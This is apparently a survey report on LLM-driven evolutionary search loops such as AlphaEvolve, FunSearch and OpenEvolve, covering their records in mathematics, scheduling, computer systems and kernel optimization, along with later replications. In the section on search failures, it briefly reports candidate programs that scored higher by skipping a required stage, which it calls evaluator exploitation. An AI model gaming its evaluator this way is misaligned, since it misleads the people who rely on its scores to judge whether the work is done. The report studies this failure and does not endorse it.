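| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | at most 868 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | at most 1.3333 |
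| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons (lower is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 | |

In the minimum overlap problem, one splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and subtracts every member of the second group from every member of the first. The aim is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For large n, the lowest possible count is roughly a fixed fraction of n, which is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. AlphaEvolve closed about 0.15% of the gap between them.

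The sums and differences problem is to determine how much more varied the differences between members of two sets can be than their sums. AlphaEvolve closed about 7% of the gap between the known lower and upper bounds. It raised the lower bound to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers, then to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for ordinary spheres. Going from 592 to 593 in 11 dimensions is more significant than it sounds, because any improvement must add at least one whole sphere and mathematicians had reached 592 only recently.

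A calculation with decimal numbers on a computer can't prove that 593 spheres fit, because rounding could hide a tiny overlap. AlphaEvolve therefore had to produce 593 points with whole-number coordinates, all closer to the centre than any two of them are to each other. Novikov and colleagues prove in a few lines that any such set of points gives a valid arrangement. The remaining check uses only whole numbers, so it involves no rounding.

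One of the reported improvements looks weaker on a closer reading, because the best known value was already much lower. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to refine one particular construction for an uncertainty principle from Fourier analysis, which limits how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined. This lowered an upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Georgiev and colleagues later cited a bound of 0.32831 by other mathematicians, and an unpublished one of 0.3102. With a different formulation, AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216, which is better than the published bound but not the unpublished one.

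### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

The November 2025 study by Georgiev and colleagues is a better guide to what AlphaEvolve can do, because it reports every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. Some of the 67 problems had been solved long ago and served as tests. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known object in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

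Some of AlphaEvolve's rediscoveries provide little evidence of its ability to search. For several classical inequalities, the best function is a Gaussian (a bell curve), and AlphaEvolve proposed it within a couple of rounds. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the language model recognising the problem and recalling the answer.

One test used a classical method that estimates how common prime numbers are from a carefully chosen list of weights, with a perfect estimate scoring 1. To make recall harder, the researchers told AlphaEvolve only that a hidden scoring function had something to do with number theory. The model still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for such problems, as important. Its final score was 0.938, below the 0.9926 that the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester reached by the same method in the nineteenth century.

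Advice from people made a large difference. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for n = 6. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers whose differences include every number up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat that record alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction.

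Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid is on a line that lies inside the set, except perhaps for that point. In two dimensions, on a q by q grid where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that smaller sets, leaving out about q^1.5 points, were possible, but not how to build them. Its results improved immediately, and it eventually found several sets of that size.

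They conclude that an expert in the problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than a non-expert did. This makes it hard to say how much of a given record is due to the loop, since the same loop would have reached a different result with different advice.

AlphaEvolve also fell short on some problems. The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality compares a function with its largest local averages, and mathematicians have proved that its best constant is about 1.5675. The obvious candidate functions don't reach it. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 without hints and about 1.533 with hints from the literature. On a problem about polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, its results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 and got worse after that.

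AlphaEvolve also searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including those of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko, and found none. This is at best weak evidence for the conjectures, because the search covers only a tiny part of the possible cases and AlphaEvolve can miss an object that exists, as it did with the Hardy–Littlewood inequality.

Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve is good at finding objects that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and they concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They emphasise the number of problems a small team could try without an expert supervising each one.

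### How the records have held up

Records of this kind can be beaten by a harder search, and some of AlphaEvolve's soon were. The best-documented case concerns the convolution of a function with itself. If the function is the distribution of a random quantity, the convolution is the distribution of the sum of two independent copies of that quantity. The problem is to find how close the convolution can come to a flat-topped block, where a perfect block scores 1.

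AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment, using a function made of 50 flat steps. Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which calculate how small changes to the function would affect the score and adjust it in the most promising direction. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it also began using gradient-based methods, combined them with other tricks, and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. They expect more steps to raise the score further.

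Ordinary numerical optimisation beat the loop's first record, and the loop then retook the record by evolving a program that used the same kind of optimisation. The first record came from a quick experiment, yet it beat the literature, which suggests that few people had worked hard on the problem.

On a related problem, however, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5053, and later to 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a numerical method from the literature. The mathematician Damek Davis then tried a range of other optimisation methods and couldn't improve the bound.

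Other search loops have overtaken AlphaEvolve as well. It raised the record for packing 26 circles in a square from 2.634 to 2.635, and ShinkaEvolve later beat that record. Georgiev and colleagues' table still listed 593 as the best known lower bound for the kissing number.

### From a construction to a proof

Each object gives a result for only one case, such as one dimension or one number of circles. To get more general results, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in their "generalizer mode". The evolved program must build an object for any size it receives, and its score is averaged over many sizes, in the hope that it will contain a pattern that works for all of them. They found that showing the model good solutions for only a few small sizes worked better than showing it many, perhaps because this encouraged simpler ideas.

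A program that works for every size anyone has tested still isn't a proof. For Kakeya sets, they passed the program on to other AI systems. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. They looked for small ones in a finite grid of p by p by p points, where p is a prime number and lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. The process had three steps:

1. AlphaEvolve found a construction that gave small sets for many primes.
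2. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google DeepMind, derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
3. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The set has size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in the lower-order terms, which matter less as p grows.

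The process worked in full only in three dimensions. In four, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which were too advanced for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. There was also no exact formula to compare with the actual sizes. The researchers discovered that the four-dimensional construction was very close to one in a paper they hadn't shown AlphaEvolve. In five dimensions, they again had to check the proof themselves.

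In other cases, people did the generalising. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler ones and added a random choice of points, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the best in the literature. Tao wrote a separate paper with the proof.

AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by Georgiev and colleagues. They believed they knew exactly which values made an inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. It couldn't rule out as many as they expected. When they looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the roots must sum to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, proved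 both after the study came out.

In that case the loop provided only examples. People interpreted them, then conjectured and proved a theorem about all polynomials of the relevant kind.

### Ramsey numbers, Zarankiewicz numbers and hardness proofs

Work in 2026 moved to problems, such as Ramsey numbers, where each new object improves a table that mathematicians have been filling in for decades. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest group size that guarantees s mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but a group of five has neither if they sit in a circle and each person knows only the two neighbours. A single network of n people with neither s mutual acquaintances nor t mutual strangers proves that R(s, t) is greater than n, so a search loop can provide lower bounds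 by finding such networks.

Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers, according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026). Bhan and colleagues borrowed the scoring method from that work for their own search on Zarankiewicz numbers, using the open-source loop OpenEvolve instead of AlphaEvolve.

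Their problem is to put as many 1s as possible into a grid. For any three rows and any three columns, the nine cells where they cross must not all contain a 1. The Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of 1s that this rule allows.

Each evolved program returns two grids. The first must obey the rule, and its score rises with the number of 1s, with a large bonus for beating the best so far. The second may break the rule, and it gets partial credit if it has few forbidden patterns relative to its number of 1s. Without the second grid, a program would get no credit for coming very close to a better solution.

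Bhan and colleagues established the maximum number of ones for three grid sizes. An 11 by 21 grid can hold 116, an 11 by 22 grid can hold 121, and a 12 by 22 grid can hold 132. The loop found grids with this many ones, and other researchers had already proved that no grid of these sizes can hold more.

For 41 other sizes, they report lower bounds that don't reach the known upper bounds. To their knowledge, these are the first explicit lower bounds for those sizes. They suggest that many of their grids may be optimal and that the remaining gap is due to weak upper bounds. There is some reason to doubt this, because when they ran the loop on seven sizes where the answer was known, it reached the right number in only four.

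The search cost about $15 to $30 per grid size. Each run started with mostly inexpensive models, which could write a basic program, but Bhan and colleagues found that they needed a more advanced model, Claude Opus 4.6, to get close to the upper bounds. The work is therefore weaker evidence than FunSearch's results that a loop can succeed with a simple code-writing model.

The evolved programs also varied considerably. Of the seven that reached a proven maximum, two did little more than print a finished grid. Two used grids in which each row repeats a pattern with a shift. The other three started from a grid, removed some 1s at random and put back as many as the rule allowed. Bhan and colleagues think this last strategy might work for other grid sizes, whereas a program that prints one grid works only for that size.

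Nagda and his co-authors had earlier used AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. According to Georgiev and colleagues, Nagda's group obtained new hardness-of-approximation results for problems including the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Such a result shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain percentage of the best one, assuming a standard conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

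A search for examples can help prove a hardness result, even though such a result is a claim about every possible algorithm. Hardness proofs often depend on a gadget, a small structure that translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. A mathematician proves once that any gadget with certain properties implies a hardness result, and that a better gadget implies a stronger one. A program can then search for the gadget, because it is an explicit object that can be scored automatically.

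## What have they delivered in scheduling and computer systems?

A scheduling rule has to work on jobs that haven't arrived yet, but the evaluator can only score it on sample workloads. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee the same gain on other workloads, whereas a cap set of 512 points stays valid. Most of the disagreement about these results is over how much of the gain carries over to new workloads.

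### A rule for packing bins

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must put each into a bin before seeing the next. The two usual rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from best fit. They evolved one rule on random instances of 120 items, then tested it on four standard datasets with increasing numbers of items, OR1 to OR4. They evolved another on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, as a percentage of that minimum. The minimum assumes the packer can see all the items in advance, so an online rule generally can't reach it.

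| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The 5,000 Weibull items need about 2,000 bins. Best fit uses about 80 more than the minimum, and the evolved rule about 14 more.

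The rule for the OR datasets avoids leaving small gaps. Items there have sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one open bin has 60 units left and another has 90. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which no item can fill. The evolved rule puts it in the second and leaves 40, which a later item might use.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what this rule does. It puts each item in a bin that would have at most 7 units left, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary. This strategy helps only if enough items follow to fill the larger gaps. With fewer than about 90 items, best fit did better on average, even on the distribution for which FunSearch had evolved the rule.

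### What happens on other items

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested whether such rules also work on different kinds of items. It compared five hand-designed rules with five evolved with help from language models, including three from FunSearch, on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets.

Best fit came first overall. The FunSearch rule described above came second. It was close to best fit on most datasets but did not win outright on any. Another FunSearch rule, evolved on the same kind of items, came eighth, though it beat all the others on one dataset. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, using on average 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

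Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numbers in the evolved rules. This changed the overall results by at most 2.5%, which suggests that the rules' structure, not just their settings, suits only certain items.

All of this is consistent with the original results. Sim and colleagues found that the FunSearch rules still easily beat best fit on the distributions used to evolve them, with 0.69% excess bins against 4.14% on 5,000 Weibull items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had shown that their rules generalise to larger numbers of similar items, which is a narrower claim than generalising to other items. An operator with a stable workload could benefit from a specialised rule, but best fit is safer if the workload is unknown or likely to change.

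Herrmann and Pallez raise a different objection, that FunSearch was compared with weak baselines. They found no earlier research on online packing for these distributions. FunSearch could tailor its rules to the distribution, which first fit and best fit ignore. Their own rule has just two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a large enough gap. They report that it is more efficient and generalises better than the evolved rules.

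They also dispute the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be easy to interpret. The Weibull rule subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, and they had to run several sets of experiments to find out what this achieves. They conclude that the bin packing results don't show that the loop contributed a scientifically interesting idea. That seems a little harsh, since their own rule came from analysing an evolved one, but people did have to extract the idea and state it in a usable form.

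### Google's rule for assigning jobs

Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, handles a similar problem in which each item is a job with two sizes, the processors (CPUs) and the memory it needs. When a machine has no memory left, engineers call its idle processors stranded resources.

The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine a score from two fractions:

c = CPUs the job needs / CPUs free on the machine

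m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 16 CPUs, 10 GB |
| c | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
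| m | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.125 + 0.8 + 6.4 + 0.156) = −7.48 |
| Free after the job | 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 14 CPUs, 2 GB |

Machine A is the better choice because it would still have room for another job of the same kind, whereas machine B would have 14 free CPUs but almost no free memory.

The terms m/c and c/m have the largest effect on the score here. Their sum is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use the same share of both resources. The other two terms favour machines with more room. A machine with 20 CPUs and 80 GB free would score −2.2, higher than machine A, although best fit would choose the fuller machine.

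The simulator that scored the candidates replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning candidate on more recent data that the search had not used, and it again beat the existing rule. The 0.7% figure comes from measurements taken after the fleet-wide rollout, and these agreed with the simulator. Outsiders would need Google's data to repeat the measurements. The rule is tailored to Google's mix of jobs, and the bin packing re-test is a reason not to assume that it would help another company as much.

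The formulation limited the damage a bad rule could do, because Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Existing code checked whether each placement was allowed, so the evaluator only had to measure how efficient a rule was.

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines. Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved code performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also preferred code because engineers can read it, predict what it will do, debug it and deploy it easily. An engineer can work through the example above in a few lines of arithmetic, but might have to interpret a very large number of weights to understand why a neural network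 chose machine A.

### Google's later claims about caches and databases

In a May 2026 company announcement, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team describes two more uses in Google's computer systems. The first is cache replacement, which means deciding what to remove from a small, fast memory to make room for new data. The team claims that AlphaEvolve found more efficient policies in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. The announcement doesn't give the size of the improvement.

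The second concerns Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner writes new data in batches and later merges them, so it may write the same data to storage several times. Write amplification is the ratio of the amount it writes to the amount the user asked it to store. AlphaEvolve changed the rules for merging and, by Google's account, reduced this ratio by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 gigabytes for every gigabyte stored, it would now write 8.

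Both claims are plausible, since replacement and merging rules are short pieces of code that a computer can score automatically. But the announcement gives no baseline, test workload or technical paper for either, and cites no independent check. These claims are much weaker evidence than the Borg result, for which Google published the formula and described the tests.

### Four case studies from Berkeley

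Researchers outside Google have published more detail about similar work. Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried search loops on 11 problems in computer systems, mainly using OpenEvolve. Their paper, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), describes four of the problems at length.

**Spot instances.** Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Moving a job to a new machine causes a delay. The task is to use spot instances as much as possible and still finish by a deadline. The best published policy checks whether the job is keeping a steady pace. If the job is behind, the policy takes any spot instance available, even one that may be taken back before the job has made much progress. The evolved policy tracks how stable spot instances have been recently. If they look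 unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits. When the deadline gets close, it pays for a normal machine.

The researchers also extended the problem to several cloud regions, for which nobody had published a policy. The evolved policy searches other regions for cheaper machines while the job has time to spare, then prioritizes finishing the job when time is short.

**Expert placement.** Some language models consist partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Popular experts can overload the processors that hold them, so the system must keep copying and rearranging experts to spread the work. DeepSeek's open-source program took about 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, and a private program from a leading AI company took 19.6. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the loads equally well.

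Much of this gain came from replacing slow Python loops with operations on whole arrays. The evolved program also deals out the experts in a zigzag, from the busiest to the least busy, going through the processors in order and then in reverse. The private program used the same trick, and Cheng and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model had seen that program in training. (The trick itself is less obscure, since people often pick sports teams this way.)

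**SQL queries.** Some SQL database queries call a language model once for every row of a table. If two successive prompts begin with the same text, the model can reuse its work on that part. The task is to reorder the rows, and the columns within each row, so that successive prompts share as much opening text as possible. A table with n rows and m columns has n! × (m!)ⁿ possible orders, which is 48 for three rows and two columns. The evolved program achieved about as much reuse as the best published algorithm but found its ordering faster, partly because it stored counts that the older program kept recalculating. The language model itself has about as much work to do with either ordering.

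**Transaction scheduling.** A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database must treat as a unit. Transactions that use the same data can conflict, so a good order shortens the total running time. In the online version, the scheduler must order transactions without advance information about most of their operations, and it can't change an order once it's fixed. Starting from random ordering, the loop reached the best published algorithm but didn't improve on it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the algorithm was in the model's training data.

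In the offline version, the scheduler has access to all the transactions and can rearrange them freely. The loop found a better method, which tries each transaction in every position and then swaps pairs.

| Task | Compared with | Reported result | Search time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Best published policy | 7% greater savings on average, up to 16.7% | 5 hours, under $20 |
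| Spot instances, several regions | The researchers' extension of that policy | 26% lower cost | 1 hour, at most $5 |
| Expert placement | Private program from an AI company | 5 times as fast | 5 hours, under $10 |
| SQL queries | Best published algorithm | 3 times as fast | 1 hour, under $7 |
| Transactions, online | Best published algorithm | No improvement | Under 2 hours, under $20 |
| Transactions, offline | The same online algorithm | 34% shorter running time | Under 2 hours, under $20 |

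The baselines differ in strength. The single-region spot instance result is the most convincing, because the loop beat a policy that had won an award at a leading conference. The offline transaction result is less convincing, because the older algorithm was designed for a scheduler with far less information and freedom.

The sizes of the gains are also uncertain. These figures come from the paper's detailed accounts, but its summary table lists speedups of 2 times for the expert placement program and 3.9 times for the SQL program, and a 20% improvement for offline transactions. Another passage gives 48% for spot instances in several regions. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

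The times and costs cover only the automatic search. Cheng and colleagues estimate that people also spent a few hours to a few days on each problem preparing prompts, evaluators and experiments. In their survey of 31 PhD students, designing and evaluating algorithms, the stages that the loop automates, took up about 40% of research time.

### How the searches failed

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to classify failures in 420 records of their searches. About a third of the failures were programs that crashed, didn't fit the evaluator or ran out of time or memory. In roughly half, the programs ran but the search stopped making progress. Some searches settled on one approach too early. Others went back and forth between two approaches, or produced a series of programs that differed only in variable names.

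The remaining failures are harder to notice because the program runs and may get a good score. In a task to improve a team of AI agents, some candidates scored higher by skipping a required stage. This is evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Other programs fitted the test data too closely. When the researchers evaluated spot-instance policies on only one pattern of availability, the resulting policy did worse on other patterns, much as the Weibull rule did on unfamiliar items.

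On a task to compress a language model's weights, the loop only adjusted the settings of a hand-written method. Each evaluation required compressing a whole model, so 200 proposals took 12 hours.

The starting program and hints also affected the results, and more help sometimes made them worse. For spot instances, the search did better when it started from a simple greedy policy than from the best published one, because starting from the published policy kept it close to that design. For transactions, a hint about grouping them into batches led the search to worse schedules.

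### Mixed results on repeat runs

The case studies were hard to compare because different students ran them with different settings. Two months later, the same group ran a more systematic study, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They tried three open-source loops on ten tasks, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each run had 100 iterations, and they repeated every experiment three times.

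Some reported gains grew. The expert placement program was now 13 times as fast as the private one, and the improvement for offline transactions rose to 60%. But the averages over three runs show that a loop can easily do worse than the human design.

For spot instances in one region, the best published policy had a cost score of 101.68, where lower is better. OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3 Pro, both worse than that policy, though it had produced a better one in the first study, when it had 400 iterations. GEPA, a loop that also shows the model detailed records of test runs, averaged 99.13 with GPT-5 and 95.69 with Gemini 3 Pro, both better than the published policy.

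Another task, Cloudcast, was to copy data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible. In the first study, OpenEvolve matched the best human design. In the second, its solutions cost on average 13% more than that design with Gemini 3 Pro and 48% more with GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues report no improvement over the human design from any of the loops.

A single successful run is therefore a poor predictor of the next run's result. Since each run cost $30 or less, an operator can afford to repeat the search and keep the best program, as long as the final comparison uses workloads that were not used in the search.

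## What have they delivered in kernel and chip optimization?

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator. Accelerators are chips that do many calculations at once, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A large language model runs the same few kernels over and over, so small time savings in one of them add up. Kernels suit a search loop because the evaluator can time each candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulator. Unlike a bad scheduling rule, which only wastes capacity, a faulty kernel can return wrong numbers, so the evaluator has to check each candidate's output as well as its speed.

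### Tile sizes for training Gemini

Each entry of a matrix product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. An accelerator keeps the matrices in a large, slow memory and copies numbers into a small, fast one before using them. If it computed the entries one at a time, it would copy the same rows and columns repeatedly. Kernels avoid this by dividing the product into blocks, called tiles, and computing a whole tile at once.

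Multiplying two n by n matrices one entry at a time means copying 2n numbers for each of the n² entries in the result, or 2n³ in total. With tiles of b by b entries, the chip copies 2nb numbers for each of (n/b)² tiles, or 2n³/b in total. Tiles of 128 by 128 therefore cut the copying by a factor of 128. But tiles that are too large don't fit in the fast memory, and the best size also depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

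Engineers usually choose the size in one of two ways. An automatic tuner times many sizes, but it has to start again whenever the shape changes. A heuristic picks a size for any shape immediately, but writing a good one takes an expert a long time. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a heuristic for an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training. They collected real input shapes from the kernel's users and split them in half. AlphaEvolve timed candidate heuristics for one half on real TPUs, and the researchers used the other half to test whether the resulting heuristic worked on new shapes.

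The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's heuristic than with the experts' heuristic, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Google now uses AlphaEvolve's heuristic in production. Novikov and colleagues also report that the search took days, whereas engineers had previously needed several months.

The overall gain is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. If 23% faster means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, which saves 18.7%. Since that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel's original share was 0.01/0.187, or about 5%, which is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

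### Compiler output and a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve has also sped up code generated by a compiler, which translates an engineer's program into chip instructions in several stages. The code the compiler produces between stages is meant for debugging, not editing. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit this intermediate code for FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, the operation a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another. The edits made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

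The compiler had already optimized this code heavily, so these gains are substantial, but they apply to a single configuration for one model that runs on GPUs. As with the tiling heuristic, the saving for the whole model depends on the share of its running time that this code takes up, which Novikov and colleagues don't report.

The circuit result is more modest. AlphaEvolve received the code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, written in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. It had to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what the circuit computes. It found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

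However, the synthesis tools that later turn Verilog into logic gates made the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Its contribution was cleaner Verilog earlier in the design process.

In Google DeepMind's May 2026 announcement, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. Novikov and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with insights for compilers that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. These are the company's own statements, and the announcement gives no area, power or speed figures for the circuit. Given the earlier case, it would help to know whether the synthesis tools would have found this circuit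 too.

### Kernel searches by other groups

Much of the work outside Google uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to complete neural networks. Each task comes with a version written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The aim is to write a faster kernel that gives the same result.

*EvoEngineer* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several search loops on 91 operations from KernelBench, each with three unmodified models. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Intel around MAP-Elites. The loop's grid sorts kernels by how they use memory, how far they depart from the original algorithm and how their parallel parts coordinate. Each feature has four levels, so the grid has 64 cells.

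*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes a system that writes kernels for the models that rank advertisements. A fixed search policy chooses which earlier kernel to build on, and language models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 write the next one. The system is only partly a search loop in the sense used so far, because a single step can involve an agent that reads files, edits code and checks it. In one example, the agent took 20 such actions to produce a kernel.

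Two other comparisons use very different baselines. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, the blogger dmytro ran OpenEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro on a former Anthropic hiring test, which involves speeding up a kernel for a simulated chip. *K-Search* (2026) compares three search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with kernels that experts wrote for FlashInfer, a library for running language models.

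| Work | Chip | Compared with | Speed relative to the baseline | Search per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmytro | Simulated | Unoptimized starting program | 68 times | 15 proposals, $3 |
| Guo and colleagues | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Starting kernels written by a language model | 2.72 times (best median) | At most 45 proposals |
| Wiedemann and colleagues | NVIDIA RTX A6000 | PyTorch | 1.24 times (single operations), 2.10 times (combined operations), on average | About $5.70 |
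| Wiedemann and colleagues | Intel Arc GPU | PyTorch | 2.73 times (combined operations), on average | 40 iterations |
| *KernelEvolve* | NVIDIA H100 | The faster of two PyTorch methods | 1.62 times (one operation) | 300 steps |
| *K-Search* | GPU | Expert kernels in FlashInfer | Rarely faster | |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The blogger's starting program took 147,734 cycles, and the loop cut this to 2,160 in about half an hour. Another 30 proposals over two hours reduced it only to 2,156, for a total cost of $9. Of all 45 proposals, 18 failed, including the first four. The choice of model also mattered a lot. With the same setup, GPT-5.2 made the program only 3.84 times as fast in 30 iterations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no progress in 20.

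Guo and colleagues' best result also depends on the model. Their fastest variant reached a median speedup of 2.72 with Claude Sonnet 4, but only 1.66 with GPT-4.1 and 1.47 with DeepSeek-V3.1. When they ran FunSearch's method on the same kernels, it reached between 1.21 and 1.34. PyTorch is a more useful baseline than a model's first attempt, and the best kernel from any method was more than twice as fast as PyTorch for 50 of the 91 operations.

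Averages can overstate these speedups. If one kernel runs four times as fast as PyTorch and another runs at a quarter of its speed, the average speedup is about 2.1, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) is 1, meaning no gain. On 111 KernelBench tasks, Wiedemann and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.32 on Intel hardware but a geometric mean of 1.38. Their loop beat PyTorch on 71% of the tasks.

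Libraries written by experts are harder to beat. Wiedemann and colleagues also tested five operations against oneDNN, Intel's own library, much of which its engineers wrote in the chip's low-level language. The evolved kernels were faster on three, at 1.79, 1.70 and 1.10 times the library's speed. For the first, the loop started from an existing implementation, and for the second, the researchers gave it an optimization idea. The evolved kernel for a matrix multiplication followed by a simple function ran at only 0.35 times the library's speed.

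The gap was also large for FlashInfer. On one type of attention kernel, OpenEvolve reached at least half the experts' speed on 50% of the workloads and ShinkaEvolve on about 40%, compared with 87.5% for the newer system in *K-Search*. On another type, neither OpenEvolve nor ShinkaEvolve reached 40% of the experts' speed on any workload. Experts have already put a great deal of work into these operations because they are among the most heavily used in language models.

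### Where the speed comes from

Meta's main example is a convolution, an operation that slides a small set of weights along a sequence, in this case a record of a user's recent activity. PyTorch's direct method runs five kernels in a row, three of which only rearrange data in memory. Engineers often speed this up by treating the sequence as an image one pixel high and using the method for images, which takes four kernels. The generated version uses two, one to prepare the weights and one to do the whole convolution without rearranging the data.

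Combining several operations in one kernel, called fusion, saves time because the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to slow memory and read them back. The speedup over the image method ranged from 1.06 times on AMD's MI350 to 4.71 times on Meta's MTIA v3. The team attributes the large speedup on MTIA to its less mature software libraries.

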